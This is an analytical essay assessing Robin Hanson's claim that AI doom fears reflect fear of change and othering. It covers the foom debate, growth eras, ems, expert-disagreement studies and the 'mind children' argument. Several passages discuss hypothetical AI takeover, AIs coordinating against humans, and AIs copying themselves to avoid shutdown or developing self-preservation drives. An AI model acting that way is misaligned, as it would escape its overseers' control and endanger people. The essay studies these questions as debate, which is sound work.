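# Robin Hanson's view that fear of AI doom is fear of change and of others

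## Where the view comes from: the 2008 debate, economic growth and brain emulations

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and the author of the blog Overcoming Bias. He did AI research from 1984 to 1993, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his university web page, *Robin D. Hanson*. Economists know him for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

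Since 2023 Hanson has argued that the worry about AI destroying humanity is mostly an old fear of the future. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he wrote that people "other" AIs, meaning that they mark them out as a dangerously different group and unite against them, partly from prejudice against metal minds and partly from fear of change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, he argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT triggered the fear by suddenly showing people a future they had dismissed as science fiction. He holds that AIs will be humanity's descendants, and that biological descendants would also come to differ greatly from people alive now. Much of the worry concerns alignment, making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity want. Hanson also applies the word "unaligned" to human descendants with different values.

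Most of the parts of this view are much older than ChatGPT.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then wrote alongside him on the blog Overcoming Bias, argued in a long series of posts about how powerful AI would arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden jump in which one AI system improves itself until it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought a foom was likely, while Hanson gave it a small chance.

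Yudkowsky began with what he called optimisation processes, such as natural selection and human thought, which hit small targets in a huge space of possibilities. He argued that in both, the part that does the optimising has stayed almost fixed. Animals grew more complex while natural selection kept working in the same few ways, and scientists made more and more discoveries with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. An AI able to rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part, because each improvement would also make it better at improving itself.

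Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with computer chips. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every eighteen months, and the researchers run as software on those computers. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The second takes eighteen months of the researchers' own time, but they now think twice as fast, so only nine months pass on the calendar. The next takes four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to three years. In symbols, if y is the time the researchers experience and t is calendar time, then dy/dt = e^y, and the solution y = −ln(C − t) goes to infinity as t approaches C. Yudkowsky wanted to show how drastically feedback can change a growth curve. He did not think this would actually happen, partly because physical limits would stop it.

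From this he concluded that a self-improving AI would most likely either stall or explode, because smooth growth would require diminishing returns to cancel the feedback almost exactly. He also thought the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans suggested that returns to better minds do not fall off near the human level, since human brains are only about four times as large. His argument worked as well for a foom lasting two years as for one lasting a week. He thought the danger came from the winning system's values. He expected researchers with shallow insight to build the first such system, and its goals to shift as it rewrote itself and then freeze for good. He called the remedy "Friendly AI", which is roughly what researchers now call alignment.

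Hanson answered with a parable in which an imaginary firm, UberTool, asks an investor for money to develop a set of tools that improve one another. The firm plans to keep the best tools to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade anyone to believe this plan. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few famous ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak to count, because better tools made his team only slightly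 better at making tools. This reply is fair, and it limits what Engelbart's failure can prove about a machine that redesigns its own mind.

The disagreement was mainly about what Hanson later called lumpy innovation, meaning progress that comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. He distinguished a system's "architecture", its most basic design, from its "content", the many small modular things it knows and can do. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and if their makers share standards, trade with one another and copy whatever leaks out, the whole industry can grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, held instead that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's power, would multiply that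 power about a million times, but he estimated that an AI would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from weaker than a person to stronger than the world. Yudkowsky thought this estimate was too high. He expected some years of slower progress first, then growth by a factor of between a hundred and a million to reach advanced nanotechnology, and more growth after that.

Neither man could settle the point with the evidence available in 2008. Hanson said that Yudkowsky's equations left out most of what matters, since dozens of factors in real economies speed one another up, yet the economy as a whole still usually grows at a steady exponential rate. Later evidence has somewhat supported Hanson. Clara Collier, who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, observed in *More Was Possible* (2025) that AI progress had been fast but had followed fairly predictable scaling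 laws, and that most safety researchers doubted an uncontrollable explosion led by a single AI. Many of these researchers still expected several competing AIs to become a threat together.

Yudkowsky had raised that possibility too. He wrote that even if no AI pulled ahead of the others, AIs as a group could agree to exclude slow and unproductive humans from their legal system. Hanson answered that AIs would depend on law and property to keep the peace among themselves, and so would hesitate to break those institutions in order to rob humans.

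Near the end of the debate, Hanson noted in "The Bad Guy Bias" that people judge a harm more severely when other people caused it. He inferred that they would worry too much about evil alien intent and too little about unintended catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed and took this as support for his own position, since people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI when he was worried about well-meaning projects going wrong. A day later, in "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson predicted that values would keep changing as humanity came to rely on machine minds. Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson did not seem very upset about this, and argued that a future in which hardly anyone shares your values ought to look nearly worthless to you. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wished it to be. He added that he could accept some changes, such as copied minds being only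 mildly bothered by death while other recent copies live on.

### Growth in eras

Hanson thinks AI is important. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started from a history of world economic output compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long, partly from population estimates. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, which extended the series back two million years. He looked for a simple curve to fit the series and found one with three eras of steady exponential growth, each more than a hundred times as fast as the last. In his account, thousands of inventions arrive within an era without changing its growth rate, but very rarely one does change it. In June 2008, a few months before the debate, he presented the idea to a wider public in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, using rounder figures.

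| Era | Doubling time in Hanson's paper (2000 revision) | Doubling time in IEEE Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Possible next era | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The two figures for industry differ because the paper's formula allows one era to blend into the next. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so the shift to farming was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, so the shift to industry has been slow, and according to the fitted formula the world economy was still in the middle of it and had not reached industry's full growth rate. Hanson assumed that growth would jump in the next era by as much as it had in earlier ones. The economy had doubled about nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under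 industry, so by comparison with the earlier eras a new one would be overdue.

This is thin evidence for so large a forecast. It rests on two or three jumps, and most of the series is guesses about prehistoric populations. A simpler version of Hanson's model, the sum of four exponential curves, put the next era's doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, published a different reading of the same history, in which growth sped up as the economy got bigger, with no need for separate eras. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, one modeller called the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might be no better than argument in words. Hanson himself wrote in the abstract of a later version that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. He also complained on Overcoming Bias that the magazine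 article opened too boldly, because the printed text said "I expect" a great discontinuity where his last draft had said that one "may" come.

Still, he took the forecast seriously enough to ask what could cause such a jump. An improvement to one sector would not be enough. Even radical nanotechnology would only cheapen manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of American output. Wages took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so a machine that could do most human work would affect the whole economy at once. Hanson had already analyzed the effect on pay in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, where machines at first raise wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, but later can take over those tasks and drive wages down.

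Both men in the 2008 debate expected machine intelligence to transform the world, and Hanson expected an economy that might double in weeks. They disagreed about who would be in charge. Hanson thought the growth would be spread across an economy of competing firms and machines, as it was in the farming and industrial revolutions, when no single farmer or factory owner took over the world.

### Ems

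In 2008 Hanson guessed that the machines would be copies of people. An em, short for brain emulation, is a software copy of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, model how each kind of part responds to signals, and run the whole thing on a computer, without having to understand how the mind works. The first em might cost many billions of dollars and the millionth perhaps a few thousand, so employers could train one excellent worker and then copy it as often as they liked. Human labour would stop earning most of the world's income, and people who owned land, or shares in the right businesses, would grow rich.

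Hanson did not expect ems or other robots to turn on their makers. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that short people do not plot to murder tall people in their sleep because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. He argued that wars happen between peoples who live apart, whereas robots would be closely involved in the human economy. The comparison assumes a lot, because short and tall people have similar abilities and live at the same speed, while humans and robots might not.

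Oxford University Press published his book on this society, *The Age of Em*, in June 2016. Hanson treats its inhabitants as human because a good enough emulation behaves as the original brain would and keeps doing the sorts of things people have always done. When a critic expressed horror at the book, Hanson replied in a comment on Econlib (2016) that this reaction made sense only if moral value depends on which atoms a creature is made of. The economist Bryan Caplan, a friendly but stubborn critic, objected on Econlib that Hanson had assumed ems were human without arguing for it, and had given biological humans only about 2% of the book. Caplan added that employers would choose the most robot-like people to copy, so ems would end up not very different from any other AI.

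Hanson expected readers to be uneasy and tried to reassure them. He argued that ems would earn barely enough to live on, but so did nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, and that people of the past would have found modern life just as horrifying. Caplan reported on Econlib that these reassurances consistently backfired. The reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, found it easy to view the em world with fear, but also took some hope from Hanson's point about the past. Even Scott Alexander, who wrote on Slate Star Codex that Hanson had influenced him more than almost anyone, joked about losing sleep over a single Hanson post.

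This reception plausibly led towards Hanson's later diagnosis. These readers were recoiling from a future full of copied human beings, so alien machine values could hardly explain all of their fear. Hanson's answer in 2023 was that people fear change. Caplan had a simpler explanation for the fear that puzzled Hanson, which was that Hanson had told ordinary people they would be "sidelined" and "earn zero wages". Fear of losing one's living is in a sense fear of change, but it is also a reasonable response to a specific loss.

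### "Why Not Wait on AI Risk?"

By the late 2010s the research field that grew out of Yudkowsky's worries was far larger, and Hanson thought it premature. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast predates ChatGPT and is now of historical interest, but it explains some of his impatience. To him, working on AI control so early was like asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

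Hanson (2022) made the case again in *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?* on 23 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. He asked readers to suppose that AI spreads as energy and transport technologies did, with many suppliers, similar prices and gradual gains. AIs would then help and hurt people mostly through familiar roles such as employer, supplier or soldier, and competition already limits the harm that anyone can do in those roles. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that seized a company or an army would be staging a coup, and owners and governments have long experience of guarding against coups by humans. Liability insurance can cover accidents. This reasoning would fail only if AI advanced in a very large, sudden jump, and Hanson saw nothing in the history of innovation that led him to expect one.

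He then considered a worry that does not depend on foom, that the world is stable and good only because of a fragile mix of habits, beliefs and institutions, and that AI will push it out of the safe range. On Overcoming Bias he observed that people have said the same about letting in too many immigrants, giving the next generation too much freedom to question inherited traditions, gay marriage, genetic engineering and social media. He called such fears "deep and reasonable", but thought they were about change in general, and that anyone who held them should try to slow all big changes instead of singling out AI.

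His own growth model makes that advice harder to follow. If machines that can do human work are the most likely cause of an economy that doubles in weeks, someone who wants slower change has a good reason to start with AI. In the 2022 post, Hanson also relies on people dealing with most problems as they appear, but in 2008 he wrote that fast machine minds would marginalise slow human committees and regulators. Competition might still prevent any one AI from taking over in such a world, but people would have very little time to notice and correct problems.

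## The claim that AI fear is fear of change and of others

In 2022 Hanson treated fear of change as one worry among several. After ChatGPT appeared, he made it his main explanation of why people fear AI and developed it in a series of essays in the spring of 2023. The essays offer two explanations, which he did not always distinguish. He thinks ordinary people dislike almost any distant future once they see it clearly. When people who have studied AI for years still disagree about its dangers, he attributes the disagreement to a tribal instinct. His explanation of the public's fear is better supported than his explanation of the specialists' disagreement.

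### Seeing the future too clearly

Hanson has spent four decades among futurists and their audiences. In his experience, most people feel vaguely optimistic about the future but quickly change their minds when someone describes it in plausible detail, as he found with his book *The Age of Em*. He thought ChatGPT had the same effect on a far larger audience.

Hanson concluded from this that if change has been good on the whole, humanity owes some of its progress to not having known what was coming. He argued that it is therefore dangerous when people do see what is coming, since they may vote to stop AI, and then the next big change, until progress ends.

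Hanson offered three comparisons. He wrote that about fifty years ago, the public saw a nuclear-powered future unusually vividly and "basically voted no". More recently, people have resisted human genetic engineering. Bursts of anxiety about automation have also come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s, each after impressive new demonstrations.

The nuclear case is more complicated than Hanson suggests. When Californians did vote, in June 1976, they rejected an initiative to restrict nuclear plants by about two to one, although their legislature had just passed a milder law that blocked new plants until the country had a way to dispose of the waste. In 1978, Austrians voted against opening a finished plant by a margin of about one percentage point. American utilities began cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, because building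 costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Public fear added to those costs through regulation and delay, so Hanson is partly right, but fear was not the only thing that stopped the reactors.

Resistance to genetic engineering has been selective. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Many critics objected that the editing could cause unintended mutations and that the girls had no medical need for it. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease with little protest, though people who simply recoiled from altered genes would have opposed that too.

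The automation scares did happen. John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930, President Johnson set up a national commission on automation in 1964, and the American writer Jeremy Rifkin predicted the end of work in 1995. They were less regular than the three-decade cycle Hanson describes, since people also worried about microchips around 1980 and about robots in the 2010s. Hanson is right that machines did not put everyone out of work. But those people feared for their wages, so their mistake is weak evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

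Scott Alexander made a more general objection in 2024, in reply to an online argument that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He pointed out that people have also worried too little, for example about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. He argued that anyone using past panics as evidence must show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubted that anyone had. He admitted that his own side sometimes argues the same way. People worried about AI like to cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one, but this example shows only that experts are sometimes wrong.

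Hanson's argument is better than the one about coffee, because he mostly uses nuclear power and genetic engineering to show how people react to a vivid future and what they may lose by refusing it. But Alexander's objection does apply to Hanson's use of the automation scares, because Hanson told worriers to learn from them.

### What the public fears

Hanson's evidence about the public included a poll from 3 April 2023, in which YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. An earlier question in the poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people, so YouGov polled 1,000 citizens a few days later with the questions in a different order and got almost identical results. When YouGov asked again in November, the figures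 were 18% and 25%.

Milder concern about AI grew after ChatGPT. AI Impacts lists a 2021 survey in which 37% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and by August 2023 Pew Research Center found that 52% did. Hanson would expect this rise if a future had suddenly become vivid, but people would also become more concerned if they had learned of a real danger.

The second YouGov poll is more useful for testing Hanson's view because it broke the answers down by AI use. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never used them. This fits the idea that seeing AI up close causes fear better than it fits Hanson's remark in Quillette that fears expand to fill gaps in our knowledge, since the people with the least experience of AI were the least afraid.

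Age had a similar effect. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65. Young people use AI more, so the two patterns may partly overlap. But the young were also more worried than the old about climate change, asteroids and alien invasion, by a similar margin, and 30% of them thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within ten years. Most of the age gap therefore probably comes from a gloomier view of humanity's chances in general. Respondents' fear was also not limited to new things, since AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

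Hanson's political prediction did better. Depending on the wording, 57% to 61% of respondents supported a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 60% even when the question included the critics' case against a pause.

The best evidence on whether worry about AI comes from a wider distrust of technology is in *Conditional Values*, in which Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries where fieldwork had begun in 2024 or 2025. About 57% of those with an opinion said AI is good rather than bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari built a statistical model to predict that answer from hundreds of others. The strongest predictor was whether a person thought science and technology make the world better, and it was among the leading predictors in every country. They also cite earlier research in which people's broader worldviews shaped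 their attitudes to AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) mentions several more studies that connect trust in science with attitudes to AI.

This partly supports Hanson's view of the public. When Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven groups by their other values, the share who thought AI good ranged only from 49% to 62%, so most of the disagreement was among people with similar outlooks. The most religious and traditional group of countries rated AI most favourably, which is strange if dislike of AI is dislike of change. A person can also think AI is good on balance and still fear that it might kill everyone. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people who specifically fear extinction from AI also tend to distrust other technologies.

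### An instinct that misfires

Distrust of technology cannot explain why people would treat AIs as enemies, so Hanson attributed this to othering. He thinks people engage in othering when they expect a conflict, or see a chance to dominate, and think they will do better by refusing to trade or negotiate with the other group. But he argued in Quillette that over the last few centuries, societies usually gained more by trading with their enemies than by trying to isolate or destroy them.

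In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson traces this fear to a rule of thumb that people seem to share. They are warier of things that differ more from what they know, and they side with similar creatures against different ones. This is often sensible, since strange things are harder to predict. But he thinks people become so wary when they hear that AIs may become very capable and very different, perhaps quickly, that they stop caring how unlikely the danger is. They then want to control AIs by means he describes as "genocide, slavery, lobotomy, or mind-control". He does not think "hate" is too strong a word for this.

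In *Fertile Factions*, Hanson offers an explanation of where the rule came from. A faction is "fertile" if its members carry more of your genes, or more of your memes (the ideas and habits that people copy from one another), than the rest of the population does. Nations, religions, professions and even hobbies can be fertile, and natural selection can favour people who support them. Other loyalties, such as those to one's own sex or generation, cannot have evolved this way. A man does not spread his genes by promoting men at the expense of women, because every child needs a parent of each sex, and a generation does not spread its genes by holding back its own children. Hanson guesses that selection produced many particular loyalties and that human minds merged them into one cruder rule, to support whoever resembles you. He compares this to sexual desire, which evolved because some sex produces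 children but extends to much sex that does not.

Hanson imagines an Earth faction that bans anyone from leaving the planet, for fear that the rest of the solar system will grow rich and Earth will become a backwater. The ban makes no evolutionary sense for most of its supporters, because their own descendants could have been among the settlers. He thinks opponents of artificial minds make the same mistake, because he expects such minds to inherit human humour, love, arguments and law.

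Hanson's explanation is ingenious, but he offers no experiment to support it. AIs carry nobody's genes, so his argument works only if they carry our memes, which worried people deny. One reader of "Fertile Factions" replied that artificial minds might be alien to all of us in both memes and mental features, and that supporting them would then mean the end of ours. A reader of "Defy Your Neck-Hairs" pointed out that people also evolved a fear of predators, parasites and enemy warriors. If AIs turn out to behave like any of these, the instinct is working properly, so we can't tell whether it is misfiring until we know what AIs will be like.

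### One factor or one model of the danger

Hanson tested his ideas on people who had long thought about AI risk. He knew of a forecasting tournament, run by the economist Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies prediction, in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. Hanson had heard a rumour that AI was the only one of four big risks on which long discussion failed to bring the two groups' estimates closer. He therefore recorded more than a dozen conversations with people including Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

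In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, from May 2023, Hanson proposed a "one-factor model" in which the single variable that best explains differences of opinion is partiality, or how strongly a person favours humans over AIs. He noticed that more partial people tended to share a set of views, nearly all of which he disagreed with.

| Topic | People more partial to humans | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Future change in human values | Slower, guided by reasons, limited by a human core | Faster, with little help from reason and no fixed core |
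| What keeps the peace today | Largely goodwill between people | Mainly law and competition |
| Early AIs | Unlike humans in values and thinking | Similar to humans, because firms build them for human roles |
| AIs as a group | Much alike, selfish, deceptive and good at joint revolt | Not much better than humans at coordinating |
| AI experiences | Worth less, or absent | No strong reason to favour human minds |

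These views span history, economics, engineering and ethics, and Hanson thought it would be puzzling for them to go together unless they had some underlying connection. He saw the same pattern in people who favour their own race, sex or nation, who also think badly of the other side's motives and believe that each side has a fixed essence. He acknowledged that seeing differences can lead to othering, as well as othering leading people to see differences.

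But the correlations are not very puzzling. Suppose someone believes that human values depend on a brain design all humans share, and that training an AI shapes how it behaves in tests without settling what it wants. They will expect human values to stay within limits and AI values to stray much further. They will also think goodwill helps keep the peace among humans, worry that AIs may lack it, and want tighter controls on AIs than on people. This belief about minds produces most of the table and does not require loyalty to anyone. A reader of Hanson's synthesis suggested another single factor, whether AIs will have values at all. He thought many worriers picture something like "grey goo", an imaginary swarm of tiny machines that mindlessly copies itself until it has consumed everything.

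The explanations make different predictions in the bottom row of the table, since a belief that AIs are dangerous gives no reason to think their experiences worthless. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how far they agreed with nine statements. He found clusters of opinion. Respondents who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that others overstated the risks. Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to take catastrophe seriously. But the belief that some AIs may have welfare we should care about had little connection with the others. Safety researchers held it most strongly, averaging 4.29 on a scale of one to five, against 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. Hanson's model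 predicts the reverse, but this is only weak evidence against it, because safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, roughly ten people at most.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, studied fewer people in more depth. In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and their colleagues brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the work, and members of effective altruism, a charitable movement much concerned with AI risk, had recommended the worried experts. The participants read, made forecasts and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

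Their estimates barely changed. The median sceptic initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse with no recovery) at 0.10%, and finally at 0.12%. The median worrier's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Six worriers lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

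Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. Both groups also thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. One of the best short-term tests they found was whether evaluators would discover, by 2030, an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, and worriers around 2045. Their forecasts of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years were much closer, at 30% for sceptics and 40% for worriers.

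The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worriers started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in long chains of theoretical argument. These are disagreements about how the world works and how to reason about it. Rosenberg and his colleagues did not measure partiality, so they cannot rule it out, and they allowed for motives that have little to do with evidence. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, which may reflect loyalty or reasonable trust. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the worriers were more open to new experiences than the sceptics, which would not fit the claim that they fear change.

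This explanation fits Hanson himself poorly. He expects an economy that doubles in weeks, so a belief in slow change cannot be why he is calm about AI and disagrees with people who worry about it.

Many leading AI worriers plainly like new technology. According to Transformer's *Book Review* of the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky started his career trying to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, because he was captivated by the progress it could bring. He changed course when he decided that such a machine might be impossible to control. This is strong evidence that fear of change doesn't explain the worries of people like him. Othering still could, since someone can love technology and still turn against a rival kind of mind. But Hanson then needs a way to detect partiality that doesn't rely on the worry it is supposed to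 explain.

### When difference is a good reason for fear

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who is himself worried about AI, took the accusation more seriously than most of its targets did. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, he reconstructed Hanson's argument in three steps. First, worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder and steal, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Second, AIs are no worse than future humans in either respect. Third, the extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

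Carlsmith rejected the charge of simple prejudice, because Yudkowsky and people like him are generally happy to care about the welfare of a sentient AI and do not mind that it runs on silicon. He also thought that some differences deserve fear, as the Nazis' did. If Bob likes to murder and you don't, and Bob is gaining power, it is reasonable to fear him and to try to stop him from killing your children. Carlsmith added that people have often mistaken harmless differences for murderous ones, and that people who worry about AI should be very wary of doing so. But even a tolerant person has to draw lines somewhere, for instance to explain why people may own laptops but not slaves.

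One of Carlsmith's readers defended a part of Hanson's charge that Carlsmith's essay had left out. People tend to see outsiders as all alike, and stories of AI takeover often treat AIs as a single team. In one such story, by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, "Alex" refers both to one copy of a model and to all the copies acting together. This looks like othering, but it could also be a fair guess about copies that share the same training. Deciding between the two would require knowing how such copies behave.

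Hanson wrote in the synthesis that he is on the autistic spectrum, and that this plausibly makes him more tolerant of strange styles of thought and less horrified by them. He added that it "doesn't obviously make me wrong". He is right, and the worriers can say the same about their instincts, because the cause of a belief does not determine whether it is true.

Hanson also argues that moral philosophers distrust intuitions that favour one's own group. This has some force against a person whose only reason for thinking a future run by machines would be worthless is a feeling that it would be. It has much less force against a prediction that AIs will kill people, because others can check that prediction without sharing the feeling. Carlsmith thought the whole dispute depended on the second step of his reconstruction, that future AIs would be no worse than future humans. Showing that worriers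 fear change and others cannot establish that step.

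## The claim that AIs are our descendants

Hanson gives two arguments that future AIs would be no worse than future humans. He says that AIs will be more like us than worriers expect, and that future people will be much less like us. Carlsmith thought Hanson had not argued enough for the first point and found the second more interesting, since it would hold even if nobody ever built a powerful AI.

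### A future that was never aligned

In April 2023 Hanson asked his readers to set AI aside and think about where humanity was already heading. He made three assumptions: that anthropologists have shown human cultures to be very plastic, that over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from ours, and in that sense they will be unaligned. Some of them may arrive while we are still alive, and they would be stronger than us in any conflict.

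Hanson admitted three differences between this future and a foom. In a foom, engineers make the descendants out of metal and mathematics, whereas here they are born to parents in the usual way, and he doubted that this mattered much. A foom also happens much faster, at a speed he thought implausible. Finally, a single AI that has conquered everything is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the humans it has overtaken. He warned that even in the slower future, older people could not count on a quiet retirement if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's rate.

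If a thousand years of change happened in ten, that would be a hundredfold speed-up, twice Hanson's minimum. A woman who was 30 at the start would be 40 when her society had moved a thousand years away from the values she grew up with. She would be a little like someone from 1026 who woke up in 2026, except that she would face more change, because change was slower for most of those centuries. Hanson estimates that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, so a thousand years at today's rate would contain about 67 doublings. He counts only about 26 in all of human history. If culture keeps pace with the economy, this woman at 40 would be more than twice as far from the society of her youth as we are from the first hunters.

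Human beings could not change that fast on their own. Values pass between people through upbringing, imitation and argument, which are limited by the speed of the human brain. A hundredfold speed-up would need faster minds, and in Hanson's account of growth, the most likely cause of such a speed-up is machines that can do human work. So the future he describes as the default without AI seems to depend on AI or ems for its speed. Without either, a 40-year-old would probably find her society about as changed as 40-year-olds do now.

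The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrased several of the conversations about AI that Hanson recorded in 2023. In one, Hanson told the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that change would not happen faster than we could adapt. Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, and Hanson said he meant whoever dominated the economy, which would do little to reassure the woman in the example.

Katja Grace questioned the assumption about plasticity, suggesting to Hanson that people keep a core of values, such as happiness, while their ways of pursuing them change. He replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and asked her how abstract the core was supposed to be. You might accept the loss of a song if hip hop survives, of hip hop if music survives, and of music if people still enjoy something like it. He could find no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered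 that if you value something, you have a reason to preserve it. That seems a sufficient answer, because someone who cannot say exactly where to stop can still recognise a future that has changed too much.

Hanson returned to the comparison in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) reduced the book to two arguments. The first is that knowing what process shaped a mind does little to help you predict what it will want in new circumstances. Nobody watching human evolution would have foreseen sucralose or sex with contraception. Likewise, nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. The second argument is that joy and value are rare among possible minds, so AIs will probably have little of either.

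Hanson thought this reasoning would "prove way too much", because it applies to any division of future creatures changed by selection or training into a small "us" and a big "them". By the same logic, we can't predict what they will want and they will be stronger, so they will kill us and we must stop them from existing. He also asked why this would matter if neither side has any joy by then. He doubted the premises too, since he thought that joy is probably common, that people can predict something about later behaviour from training, and that they may have a long time to watch AIs and reward them for behaving well.

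Some people Hanson talked to accepted the parallel but said AIs might change faster than other descendants. He replied that human culture would change fast too, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the pace at which the creatures themselves experience events. Others said human desires are less pliable than AIs' desires, but he saw little difference there.

In passages Hanson quotes, however, Yudkowsky and Soares predict a mind almost entirely unlike anything human evolution and culture have produced. Their argument depends on how different a mind is from ours, as well as on whether it changes. A child born in 2500 may well have much the same brain as a child born now, and no known society has raised people indifferent to pain, food and friendship. Hanson suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA, and this is probably the real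 disagreement.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers of a copy of the review disagreed about whether human tastes could have been predicted. Falk Lieder thought a taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because evolution builds crude detectors for useful things, and new things can set them off. Erich Grunewald answered that this reasoning would not have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism. If Grunewald is right, values are hard to predict even in creatures with human brains, which supports Hanson's parallel and Yudkowsky's warning equally.

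### Mind children

Besides making human descendants seem stranger, Hanson has tried to make AIs seem closer to us. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette in August 2023, he called AIs our "mind children", a phrase he credits to the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. He wrote that people evolved to be wary of powerful strangers who live alongside and compete with them, but also to favour their own descendants, even very different ones. He said that fighting your descendants because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

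Hanson counts AIs as descendants by widening the word "gene" to cover whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants. For billions of years these parts were mostly DNA, but he argues that for at least the last ten thousand years they have mostly been culture. Companies want AIs that can share our world, so they are giving them our tendencies to value laughter, love, art, law and liberty. AIs that help build better AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on.

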